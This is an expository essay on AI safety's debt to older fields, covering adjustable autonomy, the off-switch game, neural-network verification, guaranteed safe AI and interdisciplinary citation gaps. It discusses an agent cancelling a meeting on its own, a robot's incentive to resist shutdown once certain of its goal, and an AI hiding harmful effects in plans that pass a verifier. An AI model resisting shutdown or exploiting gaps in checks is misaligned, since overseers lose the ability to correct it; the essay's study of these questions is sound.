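Researchers use the term *adjustable autonomy* for systems that change how much they decide for themselves. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described LookOut, a calendar assistant that could act, do nothing, or ask the user. It chose the option with the highest expected value given its uncertainty about what the user wanted.

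In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied what happens when the user doesn't answer. Their research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, in which each person had a software agent named Friday. Between June and December 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users.

An early version learned from examples when to act and when to ask, and acted on its own if nobody replied within five minutes. One agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

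The improved version weighed the quality of a decision against the delay in getting it. Suppose Friday's own guess is worth 4 points, the user's answer is worth 10, and each minute of delay subtracts half a point. Users at their desks replied in about five minutes, so asking one is worth 7.5 points on average. Users on handheld devices took about an hour, so asking one would be worth −20, and Friday should decide for itself.

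Friday could also plan several steps ahead. For example, it might ask the user, postpone the meeting to allow more time if no answer came, and decide for itself only as a last resort. Scerri and colleagues computed these plans by solving an MDP. Users could also add firm rules, such as one that forbade Friday to act alone shortly before a meeting.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot wants whatever is good for the person but is uncertain how good a proposed action would be. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

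Let U be the action's value to the person and π(U) the probability that she allows it. Switching off is worth 0. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot assigns an action a value of +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the person always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore gains 6 points on average by leaving the switch alone.

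The next table repeats the calculation for more confident robots and for a person who makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

A robot that is 70 percent certain its action is right should wait for the person's decision unless the person errs more than 46 percent of the time. At 99 percent certainty, it should act alone even if the person errs only 2 percent of the time. If the robot is completely certain, waiting gains nothing when the person never errs and leads to worse results when the person sometimes does.

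The main objection to relying on uncertainty for safety is that the robot's incentive to let people switch it off shrinks as it learns. The incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain of something false, which is when people most need the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves prove the result about certainty and warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Making the robot artificially unsure can preserve the incentive, but the robot then chooses worse actions.

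They also analyse a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. With a perfectly rational person and a mean of 10, the gain from waiting is 0.83 when σ is 10 and only 0.04 when σ is 5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a standard game of incomplete information, which allows similar calculations for other beliefs and other kinds of human error.

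### What the off-switch game repeats

The robot's three options match LookOut's choice between acting, doing nothing and asking. "The Off-Switch Game" cites Fern and colleagues, but not Horvitz, Scerri, Pynadath or Tambe. Its basic decision rule, to defer when a person's decision is worth more than the agent's own, is a restatement of adjustable autonomy. The theorem that waiting never hurts when the person is rational is a credited adaptation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it is exactly analogous to the known theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

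Their formula for cases where people make mistakes is a new result on an old problem. They also apply the rule to a danger that Scerri and colleagues did not consider, which is that an agent might disable the means of correcting it. Friday could act without asking, but Scerri and colleagues had no reason to worry that it would stop its user from overruling it.

The older work covers practical matters that the game leaves out. In the game, a person always answers, and the robot loses no points by waiting for her. If waiting lost it more than 6 points, even the robot with 70 percent confidence should act alone. A user's rule that Friday must ask also remains in force however confident Friday becomes, so it avoids the objection about certainty. Scerri and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds the best plan within such rules, and proved it correct. The proof assumes the rules stay as the user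 wrote them, so it would not protect a user whose agent could change them.

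## Proving that a learned system is safe

A learned safety filter can guarantee safety only if someone verifies the network inside it. Amodei and colleagues doubted in 2016 that this was feasible for modern machine learning. Verification researchers had some reason to try anyway, because they had been analysing programs for decades and a trained network is a simple kind of program, a long list of multiplications, additions and conditional steps.

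### Computing with ranges

In his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, the mathematician Ramon Moore calculated with ranges instead of single numbers. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 3 and 5, then a + b lies between 4 and 7, and a − b lies between −4 and −1. A program that carries ranges through a calculation produces a range that must contain the true answer, even if the inputs are uncertain or the computer rounds along the way.

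That range can be much too wide. Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose two identical units receive the same x, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each unit a range of 0 to 1, so it gives the difference a range of −1 to 1, because it ignores the fact that both units share an input. Numerical analysts call this the *dependency problem*, and it is severe in networks, where thousands of units share the same inputs.

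In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot gave such methods a general theory, called *abstract interpretation*. An analyst runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as a range, a sign, or a shape that records how variables relate, instead of on particular values. The analysis is *sound* if the description contains every value that the program could produce. A sound analysis can raise false alarms, but it never misses a fault of the kind it checks for. By 2003 a tool called Astrée had used the method to show that an Airbus flight-control program was free of run-time errors such as division by zero.

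### Reluplex and interval training

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied abstraction to neural networks in 2010, but only to very small ones. The breakthrough was Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2017. They tested it on 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units that can each be on or off, which makes about 10^90 combinations.

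Reluplex avoids trying every combination of units being on or off. It starts with the simplex method, a 1947 operations-research algorithm for problems with linear conditions, and at first lets a unit's output differ from the value its input should produce. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, with the unit on or off, only when the same unit keeps needing repair. Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

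Other researchers went back to intervals, because bounding a whole network with them takes roughly as much computation as running it twice. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and offsets b, then its outputs before the ReLU have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. For a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.6, the midpoint is −0.65 and the half-width is 1.15, so the output ranges from −1.8 to 0.5 before the ReLU and from 0 to 0.5 after it.

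The resulting interval bounds are nearly useless on an ordinary network. In 2018 Matthew Mirman and colleagues at ETH Zurich, and then Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, trained networks to score well on the worst case that the intervals allow, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. Program analysts had normally taken the program as given and looked for a tighter analysis, but these groups changed the network to suit a crude one. This was a new result, and both groups acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Mirman and colleagues put "abstract interpretation" in their title, and Gowal and colleagues present their method as derived from interval arithmetic and cite Mirman's paper.

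### One bound, derived several times

A better remedy for the dependency problem is to enclose each unit's graph between straight lines. Suppose the input x to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 2. The tightest convex region around the unit's graph is then a triangle with sides y = 0, y = x and y = ⅔(x + 1). Rüdiger Ehlers, a co-author of the shielding paper, used this triangle to verify networks in 2017. His method is slow because it needs a linear program for each bound. With only one line above the graph and one below, a computer can instead trace every bound back to the network's inputs with matrix multiplications. In the example of the two identical units, both lines are y = x, so the computed difference is exactly 0.

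Between late 2017 and the end of 2018, at least three groups arrived at the same pair of lines, y = ⅔(x + 1) above and y = ⅔x below:

- Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, in machine learning, derived it from the dual of a linear program.
- Lily Weng and colleagues, also in machine learning, bounded the units directly.
- Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, who study program analysis at ETH Zurich, used *zonotopes*, a family of shapes already familiar in abstract interpretation.

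In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues described a single framework that covers all three methods.

The bound for a single unit was older than any of them. Affine arithmetic, which João Comba and Jorge Stolfi proposed in 1993 to address the dependency problem, replaces a curve with a band between two parallel lines. For a convex curve, the narrowest band runs between the chord and the parallel line that touches the curve from below. On the range from −1 to 2, the chord of the ReLU is y = ⅔(x + 1) and the parallel line is y = ⅔x. So the 2018 bound is a known approximation applied to each unit. The new part was propagating it through networks with thousands of units quickly enough to train against it.

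The next improvement was also discovered twice. For this unit, y = x is a better lower line than y = ⅔x because it leaves an area of 1.5 between the lines instead of 2. Huan Zhang, Weng and colleagues presented CROWN, a method that makes this choice, at a machine-learning conference in December 2018. Singh and colleagues presented theirs, DeepPoly, at a programming-languages conference in January 2019. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one team's description of its tool, in which the team uses the two names interchangeably for the same kind of bound. The methods were published a month apart, so this was a simultaneous discovery and not a case of one group neglecting the other's work.

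### How large a network a verifier can handle

Since 2020, verification researchers have held an annual competition in which tools are tested on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. Seven tools competed in 2025 and 13 in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools again combine linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier cases. Operations researchers introduced branch and bound in 1960. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses cutting planes and mixed-integer programming, two more methods from operations research, and its developers keep the original names for both.

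The table gives the winner's results on five of the 2026 problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice (the Reluplex networks) | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety functions for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
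| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verification of the aircraft networks has improved greatly. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Progress on network size has been smaller. The network with the most parameters in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, and the problem set built on it dates from 2022.

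Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 questions about them unresolved. This is partly because the designers of the transformer set removed the questions that simple bounds could answer, while some of the VGG-16 questions change only a single pixel. Transformers also multiply their internal values together and compare them with one another, and these operations are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions. Nobody found a counterexample, but the designers had also removed most questions that have one, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so its reported proofs need confirmation.

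*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends its bounds to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019 that, like modern language models, is a transformer. It checks whether the predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the model's internal representation of the text. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 54 percent of 50 samples when it increased its error estimate by 50 percent, but some of those certificates were false. When it doubled the estimate instead, a search found no false certificates, and the rate fell to 40 percent. Choosing a safety factor by looking for failures is sensible engineering, but a verification researcher would not call the result a proof.

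Kimi K3, an open-weight language model from July 2026, is much larger than these networks. Kimi (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as VGG-16. The model card, *Kimi K3*, puts the number active at any one time at 104 billion, still about 750 times as many. One obstacle to verifying larger networks is memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools have to fit a network's weights and all the coefficients of its bounds into the memory of a single chip. They adapt two techniques that developers use to train large models across many chips. More memory would let a tool compute bounds for a bigger network, though the bounds could still be too loose to prove anything.

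### What the proofs are about

Most competition problems concern *local robustness*. The tool takes one picture, allows every pixel to change by a small amount, and tries to prove that the network's label stays the same. Training a network to have even this modest property lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers trained with interval methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The most accurate of those built to withstand changes of 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range, labels 57.74 percent of test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 34.60 percent. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90 percent correctly, but with no guarantee of robustness.

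Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* thought such specifications describe narrow and artificial threats. The pixel specification lets each pixel change independently by up to 3 percent, but a car's camera has to cope with rain, fog and stickers on signs, which change the image in other ways. Researchers choose the pixel specification largely because they can state it precisely.

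The problem is even clearer with language. One set in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, deals with chatbots that must admit to being machines and with medical questions that could draw harmful advice. Its designers take a sentence, such as a user's question about whether she is talking to a robot, and generate variants with the same meaning. They use a language model to convert each variant into 30 numbers, treat each set of numbers as a point, and draw the smallest box that contains all the points. The test is whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases and found a mislabelled point in 662 of them. In the rest, the proof covers only the classifier's behavior within the box. It does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new wording of the question may fall outside the box.

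Control problems suit verification much better. The set of safety functions in the table comes from researchers who train a network to mark out a safe set and then require a proof that the system can never leave it. This property covers the entire state space, so proving it provides the guarantee that learned filters such as ReGuard lack. The winner and two other tools settled all 12 cases. But the largest of these systems has six state variables, while the four-legged robot in Oh and colleagues' tests has 36.

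Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs too. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or unsupported. α,β-CROWN was one of the eight, and its only error came on a set of problems designed to catch unsound tools. One new tool gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes to a bug introduced late in how it wrote out counterexamples. The organisers plan to eventually require each tool to write out a proof that a separate program can check.

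### Guaranteed safe AI and the stop sign

A verified network is one part of a car or a robot, and the older fields have mostly proved things about whole systems. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the practice with a car approaching a stop sign. Let D be the distance to the sign, v the speed, A the greatest acceleration, b the braking rate and ε the longest time between decisions. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

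2bD ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

With v = 10, A = 2, b = 5 and ε = 1, D must be at least 25.4 metres, the same answer as for the car and the wall. A theorem prover can confirm that a car that follows this rule never passes the sign, however many decisions it makes. Engineers have proved similar theorems about cruise control, quadcopters and the European train control system.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes something similar for advanced AI. A *world model* predicts the effects of each output of the AI system. A *specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* then checks that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification, perhaps only with a certain probability. Each output has to pass this check before it can affect the world. In the stop-sign example, the world model is the set of equations for the car's motion, the specification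 is that the car never passes the sign, and the verifier is the theorem prover.

The architecture adapts established practice, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit research on provably safe controllers. Their proposal differs from that research mainly in scope. A control engineer models a car with perhaps a dozen equations, whereas they want to model whatever surroundings an advanced AI system might affect. They hope that AI will help to build these models. This modelling is still a research programme, and it would be a new result if it succeeded.

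Fulton and colleagues had already listed three assumptions of the older practice that learned systems break: the designer knows where the relevant objects are, what every other agent might do, and how the machine will move. A self-driving car has to find the stop sign in a camera image rather than receive D as an input, and the theorem does not cover a car that fails to detect the sign. Their program, FOSSIL, located objects in a video game by matching them against stored pictures, then applied verified rules to the positions. They acknowledge that it offers no assurance that the matching is right.

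### The objections and the replies

The best-known case against the proposal is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes it at length. Dickson's main objection is that a proof would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about its onboard software but none about the landing itself or a transistor failing in the computer.

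The reply concedes that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as its predictions are true. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A car that starts braking 50 metres from the sign at 20 metres per second will stop in time at any braking rate of at least 4 metres per second squared, so the model only has to be right that the rate is at least that high.

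This approach works well for a car, and control engineers have used it for decades. It requires true bounds instead of an exact model, but no proof can show that the bounds are true. If wet leaves reduce the braking rate to 3, the car needs almost 67 metres to stop and overshoots the sign. The engineer could widen the bounds, but to allow for a braking rate of 1, the car would have to start braking 200 metres away. Experiments show which bounds are reasonable for road friction, but nobody has comparable bounds for what a reader will do after a conversation with a chatbot. If those bounds were wide enough to be certainly true, the chatbot could give almost no answers.

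The proponents' other defence is a runtime monitor that hands control to a cautious backup when the model's predictions fail, much as in the Simplex architecture. They cite a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that modelled the soft rubber of the bat as three springs. The simulation had no proven limit on its error, but it was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, and a monitor could have caught larger deviations. A monitor works if it detects the deviation while there is still time to recover.

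Dickson also objects that proponents promise failure rates of zero. According to the reply, most of the guarantees they have in mind are weaker, such as a proof that the probability of overheating is at most 1 percent. He also complains that guarantees might last only a short time. The reply's solution is that an operator could approve an AI system for a limited period and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again. Both answers are reasonable, and they bring the proposal closer to existing safety engineering than its name suggests.

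The specification is harder to defend. Proponents would let public deliberation settle how much risk is acceptable, which helps decide who sets the limits but not how to define "harm" in logic. Some requirements are hard to state formally even for software. A programmer can prove that her program never writes outside its own memory, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's database, she would need a model of every database it might contact. Critics add that a very capable AI system could hide a harmful effect inside a plan that passes the check. Such a plan would pass only if the specification or the world model left out the effect, so this is the same problem of incompleteness, except that the system is now looking for omissions to exploit.

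Verification researchers had voiced much of this doubt themselves. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) considered it unrealistic to expect anyone to verify a whole autonomous machine, and unlikely that anyone would ever formalise every requirement. They expected more from runtime monitors and backup controllers. Fulton and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar difficulties, partly because relying on test driving alone is also a poor option. Showing that a car is safe this way takes an unrealistic number of miles, and any change to the software means starting again.

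### The critique of 1979

Computer scientists had a similar argument long before neural networks were in wide use. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification could never do for software what proof does for mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it elsewhere. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would read them. They also pointed out that requirements start out informal, so the step from requirements to a formal specification cannot itself be formally proved. Real programs also change constantly, and somebody must redo the proof each time.

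The point about specifications recurs in the debate over guaranteed safe AI. *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, more closely anticipates Dickson's point about models. In 1960 an American early-warning system reported a missile attack when its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith attributed the error to a model of the world that left out the moon. He concluded that a program can match its specification and still fail, because the specification rests on such a model.

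De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were too pessimistic in 1979 about proof itself. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, and hardly anybody has read all of it. People trust it because a small program, which many people have examined, checks every step. They still have to read the specification and the list of assumptions, which in 2009 included a correct compiler and working hardware. On this point the 1979 critics, and Smith after them, were right.

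### When AI systems write the proofs

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, which explains why few projects followed its example. That obstacle is shrinking because AI systems in 2026 write long machine-checked proofs, including proofs of research mathematics. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to theorems about seL4 itself. A checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so developers can use proofs from an AI system they do not trust. George Necula proposed this arrangement in the 1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*, in which a program from an untrusted source comes with a proof that it is safe. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) reuses much of that name.

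An AI system can redo a proof overnight, which weakens the 1979 objection that programs change too often. AI systems can also help build the verification tools. A sound analysis needs a separate rule for every operation in a network, and *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes the search for such rules as still largely manual, then uses language models to help with it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, and none of its answers was marked incorrect.

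Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely conjectured, some true properties of these networks therefore have no short proof, however good the prover is. Developers can avoid this problem by training networks to be easier to verify, as interval training does, but those networks are less accurate.

A prover also takes the model and the specification as given. Suppose an AI system writes a flawless proof that a car stops at the sign, assuming that the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, but the car's worn brakes manage only 4. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and starts to brake 40 metres away, as the proof permits, it passes the sign at about 9 metres per second. An AI system could help measure the brakes, but the evidence would then come from the measurement, not the proof.

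De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued in 1979 that showing a program agrees with its specification is informative only if the two have independent origins. This matters more now, because one AI system may write the program, the specification and the proof. The same misunderstanding can then appear in all three, and the checker will accept the result. To catch it, a developer has to read the specification herself or have someone else write it.

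## Why results fail to move between fields

Some old results keep their original names in AI safety, such as interval arithmetic and branch and bound, which verification researchers applied to neural networks. But Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on side effects stopped getting attention even from planning researchers. Five explanations could account for the difference: the fields use different words, their members rarely meet, researchers gain more from speed and novelty than from reading older work, the older methods don't fit large learned models, or the older fields never promoted their results. Several may be true at once, but each makes a prediction that could turn out false.

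### Different words for the same mathematics

A reinforcement-learning researcher maximises a *value function*, the reward still to come. A control engineer minimises the *cost-to-go*, which is the same quantity with its sign reversed. Control engineers also prove that a system is stable by finding a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and never increases over time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two vocabularies and notes that in a standard linear problem the best cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function.

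Suppose a robot is s metres off its line and can shift by a metres at each step. Each step costs s² + a². The best rule is a = −0.618s, which gives a cost-to-go (the total cost of all remaining steps) of 1.618s². A robot that starts 10 metres off has a cost-to-go of 161.8. After one step it is 3.82 metres off and its cost-to-go is 23.6, a fall of 138.2, which is exactly the cost of the step. The cost-to-go keeps falling in this way while the robot is off its line, so the robot must settle on it. A machine-learning researcher who has computed this cost-to-go, or value function, already has a control engineer's stability proof, but is unlikely to learn that by searching for "value function".

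Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Cultural Holes*, measured such barriers across the JSTOR archive of academic papers. They used citations to sort the papers into fields and counted how often each field used each phrase. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) describes the idea behind their measure as a writer and a reader with different codebooks. If pᵢ(x) is how often the writer's field uses term x and pⱼ(x) how often the reader's field does, the efficiency of communication is

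E = Σ pᵢ(x) log pᵢ(x) / Σ pᵢ(x) log pⱼ(x)

Suppose half the technical terms in control papers are "state", a quarter are "cost" and a quarter are "costate". The shortest code for these terms averages 1.5 bits per term. If machine-learning papers use "state" and "cost" just as often but "costate" only once in 64 terms, a code built for machine-learning papers averages 2.5 bits per term on control papers. Its efficiency is 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, and the whole loss comes from the unfamiliar word "costate".

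Vilhena and colleagues found that fields communicate less efficiently the further apart they are in the citation network, and that the decline is faster for some fields than for others. Jargon sharply divides the ecological sciences, while the social sciences are fairly well integrated. Because the measure counts terms, it can't detect when two fields use the same word for different things, as AI safety and control theory do with "control".

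It is also unclear whether jargon causes the separation between fields or results from it. *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Lucy and colleagues in which papers with more specialised terms got fewer citations from other disciplines. But jargon also develops when people work together. In *Jargonization, Language Development*, Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026) had teams identify abstract shapes under time pressure for up to 15 rounds. Earlier work with the same task had shown that a team's messages become shorter and turn into a private jargon as its members gain experience. Two groups that never meet would end up with different words even if they started with the same ones.

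Differences in vocabulary can explain some of these failures, but not all of them. Constrained MDPs kept their name in both fields, and the machine-learning papers on cost limits cite Altman. Weld and Etzioni wrote of "dont-disturb" conditions, and people who later searched for "side effects" missed their work. But "Constrained Policy Optimization" does not cite Bhatnagar's 2010 paper, even though that paper's title contains "actor–critic algorithm", a standard term in reinforcement learning.

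### Communities that rarely meet

Even when two fields use the same terms, results can fail to move between them if nobody reads both literatures. Raynaud's disease makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet* recounts that by the mid-1980s, a few medical papers had reported that Raynaud patients have unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. Other papers had reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Both groups of papers used the term "blood viscosity", but they did not cite each other, and nobody proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's until the information scientist Don Swanson did in 1986. He had no medical training and worked only from published articles.

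Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, reported that a clinical trial had supported his hypothesis. The trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), had 32 patients. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before exposure to cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease. Among them, five of the 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the cold test, compared with one of the nine on olive oil.

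Swanson's case is unusually good evidence that useful knowledge can sit unconnected in print, because someone later tested the connection. Neither literature contained the other's result, so this is not a case of rediscovery. It does show that a common vocabulary doesn't make people read each other's work, since Swanson found the link through terms the two literatures shared.

The historian of science Peter Galison found similar divisions inside physics. *Trading Zone* describes how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have separate journals, conferences and circles for exchanging drafts, and may use words such as "mass" differently. They still work together, much as two peoples can trade goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean. Galison calls the places where this happens *trading zones*.

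A formal-methods researcher can supply a shield for a machine-learning researcher's learner without either having to master the other's theory, as long as both agree on which actions the shield may block. The drawback is that the machine-learning researcher can use the shield for years without hearing of supervisory control.

AI safety researchers have fewer occasions to exchange results with other fields than physicists do. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons non-academic colleagues had given him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, one was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." To join the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. People interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named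 insularity among the field's mistakes, although they did not agree on the main ones.

Training also keeps the groups apart. Stephen Casper writes in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023) that he has often heard people in AI safety advise newcomers to start a project instead of reading much. The Berkeley researcher Ben Recht writes in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026) that robust control, the theory of controllers that tolerate errors in their models, is seldom taught, and that he isn't sure Berkeley ever offers it. He says in *Maximum Principles* (2026) that everyone in machine-learning classes treats control as one more optimisation problem. Students taught this way may see no reason to study control further.

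This explanation relies heavily on the few people who belong to both fields, so papers with such an author should credit older work far more often. Jaime Fisac's papers on language-model guardrails do credit it. But Rüdiger Ehlers had just compared reactive synthesis with supervisory control when he co-wrote the shielding paper, which mentions only reactive synthesis. Planning researchers, who needed no go-between, overlooked a paper from their own conference. Having an author from both fields evidently helps, but what that author knows about older work doesn't always get into the paper.

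### Rewards for speed and novelty

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described colleagues who expect human-level AI within two years and so think they can't spend time writing. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference, which weakens the reason to submit them. A researcher in that position has little to gain from spending a month on control textbooks, which may show that the idea isn't new.

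A group can reasonably skip searching another field's literature even when the search would save time across all groups. Suppose a search takes two weeks and has a one in five chance of finding a result that saves six weeks. On average, the search saves the group only 1.2 weeks, so the group skips it. If ten groups face the same problem and would all use the result, the search would save them 12 weeks in total on average, but no single group has a reason to do it.

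Casper gives an example from interpretability. Machine-learning researchers had studied "entanglement", the mixing of several concepts in one neuron or direction, since at least 2012. From 2017, AI safety researchers published influential work on what they came to call "polysemanticity" and "superposition". Casper argues that their early papers barely engaged with the older literature and that the new names then kept two groups working separately on the same problem. He adds that a later paper discussed the earlier work much more thoroughly.

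Some readers disputed his examples. One replied that "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the overlap between interpretability and automatic programming. Another commented that reinvention was valuable in itself but didn't say why. One argument for it is that someone who derives a result again understands it well and may notice what the first discoverer missed, though they can do so and still cite the earlier paper.

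Slow review doesn't necessarily catch missing references. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through drafts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

Haste is probably not the main cause, because researchers in slower fields also repeat old results. Tai worked out her formula in 1981 and published it in a medical journal 13 years later, so she had ample time to check a calculus textbook. Haste may still make the problem worse in AI safety. Comparing the same researchers' forum posts and journal articles on one subject would test this. If the articles cite no more of the older work than the posts do, time pressure is not the reason it is left out.

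### Older methods that may not fit

Some researchers know the older methods and have decided against them. Amodei and colleagues chose to leave verification aside in 2016, and Turner and colleagues chose not to rely on constraints. If they were right, AI safety lacks the older methods by choice rather than by oversight.

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that the judgement is mistaken and that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. He complains that much alignment work consists of observations about particular models, which makes results hard to generalise or compare. He proposes describing an AI system as ten layers, from the hardware at the bottom to law and society at the top, and stating what one can measure and adjust at each layer. One could then use control theory to work out how a change in one layer affects the next.

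He illustrates this with two layers. In the lower layer, each training step changes a model's weights w slightly, with some random noise, and a controller steers them towards a target w*. In the upper layer, a score for the model's behaviour, such as toxicity, is a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise. The controller receives only the score, so it estimates the weights from the score and corrects them. Standard formulas give the best estimator and the best controller.

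The example shows how the layers would connect, but Perrier offers no experiment and assumes away most of the difficulty. A developer who knew the target weights w* would already have the safe model, and nobody knows of a weighted sum of a language model's parameters that measures how toxic its answers are.

Critics say that classical control can't describe language models because they have billions of parameters, behave in strongly nonlinear ways and develop abilities that nobody designed. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control were made for uncertain systems, that engineers routinely use approximate solutions, and that the aim is principled performance within a computing budget, not perfection. He answers the objection that a formal objective invites gaming by saying that this is true of every method that optimises something. Both replies are fair, and they show that control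 theory is not limited to small, fully known systems, but they don't show that any of its methods works on a language model.

Recht, who teaches control, is more sceptical of it than Perrier is. He writes that no problem with even a modestly long horizon can be solved exactly, and that when the controller can't measure everything, the problem is at best PSPACE-complete and at worst undecidable. Only the linear problem with quadratic costs remains tractable, and even that can mislead.

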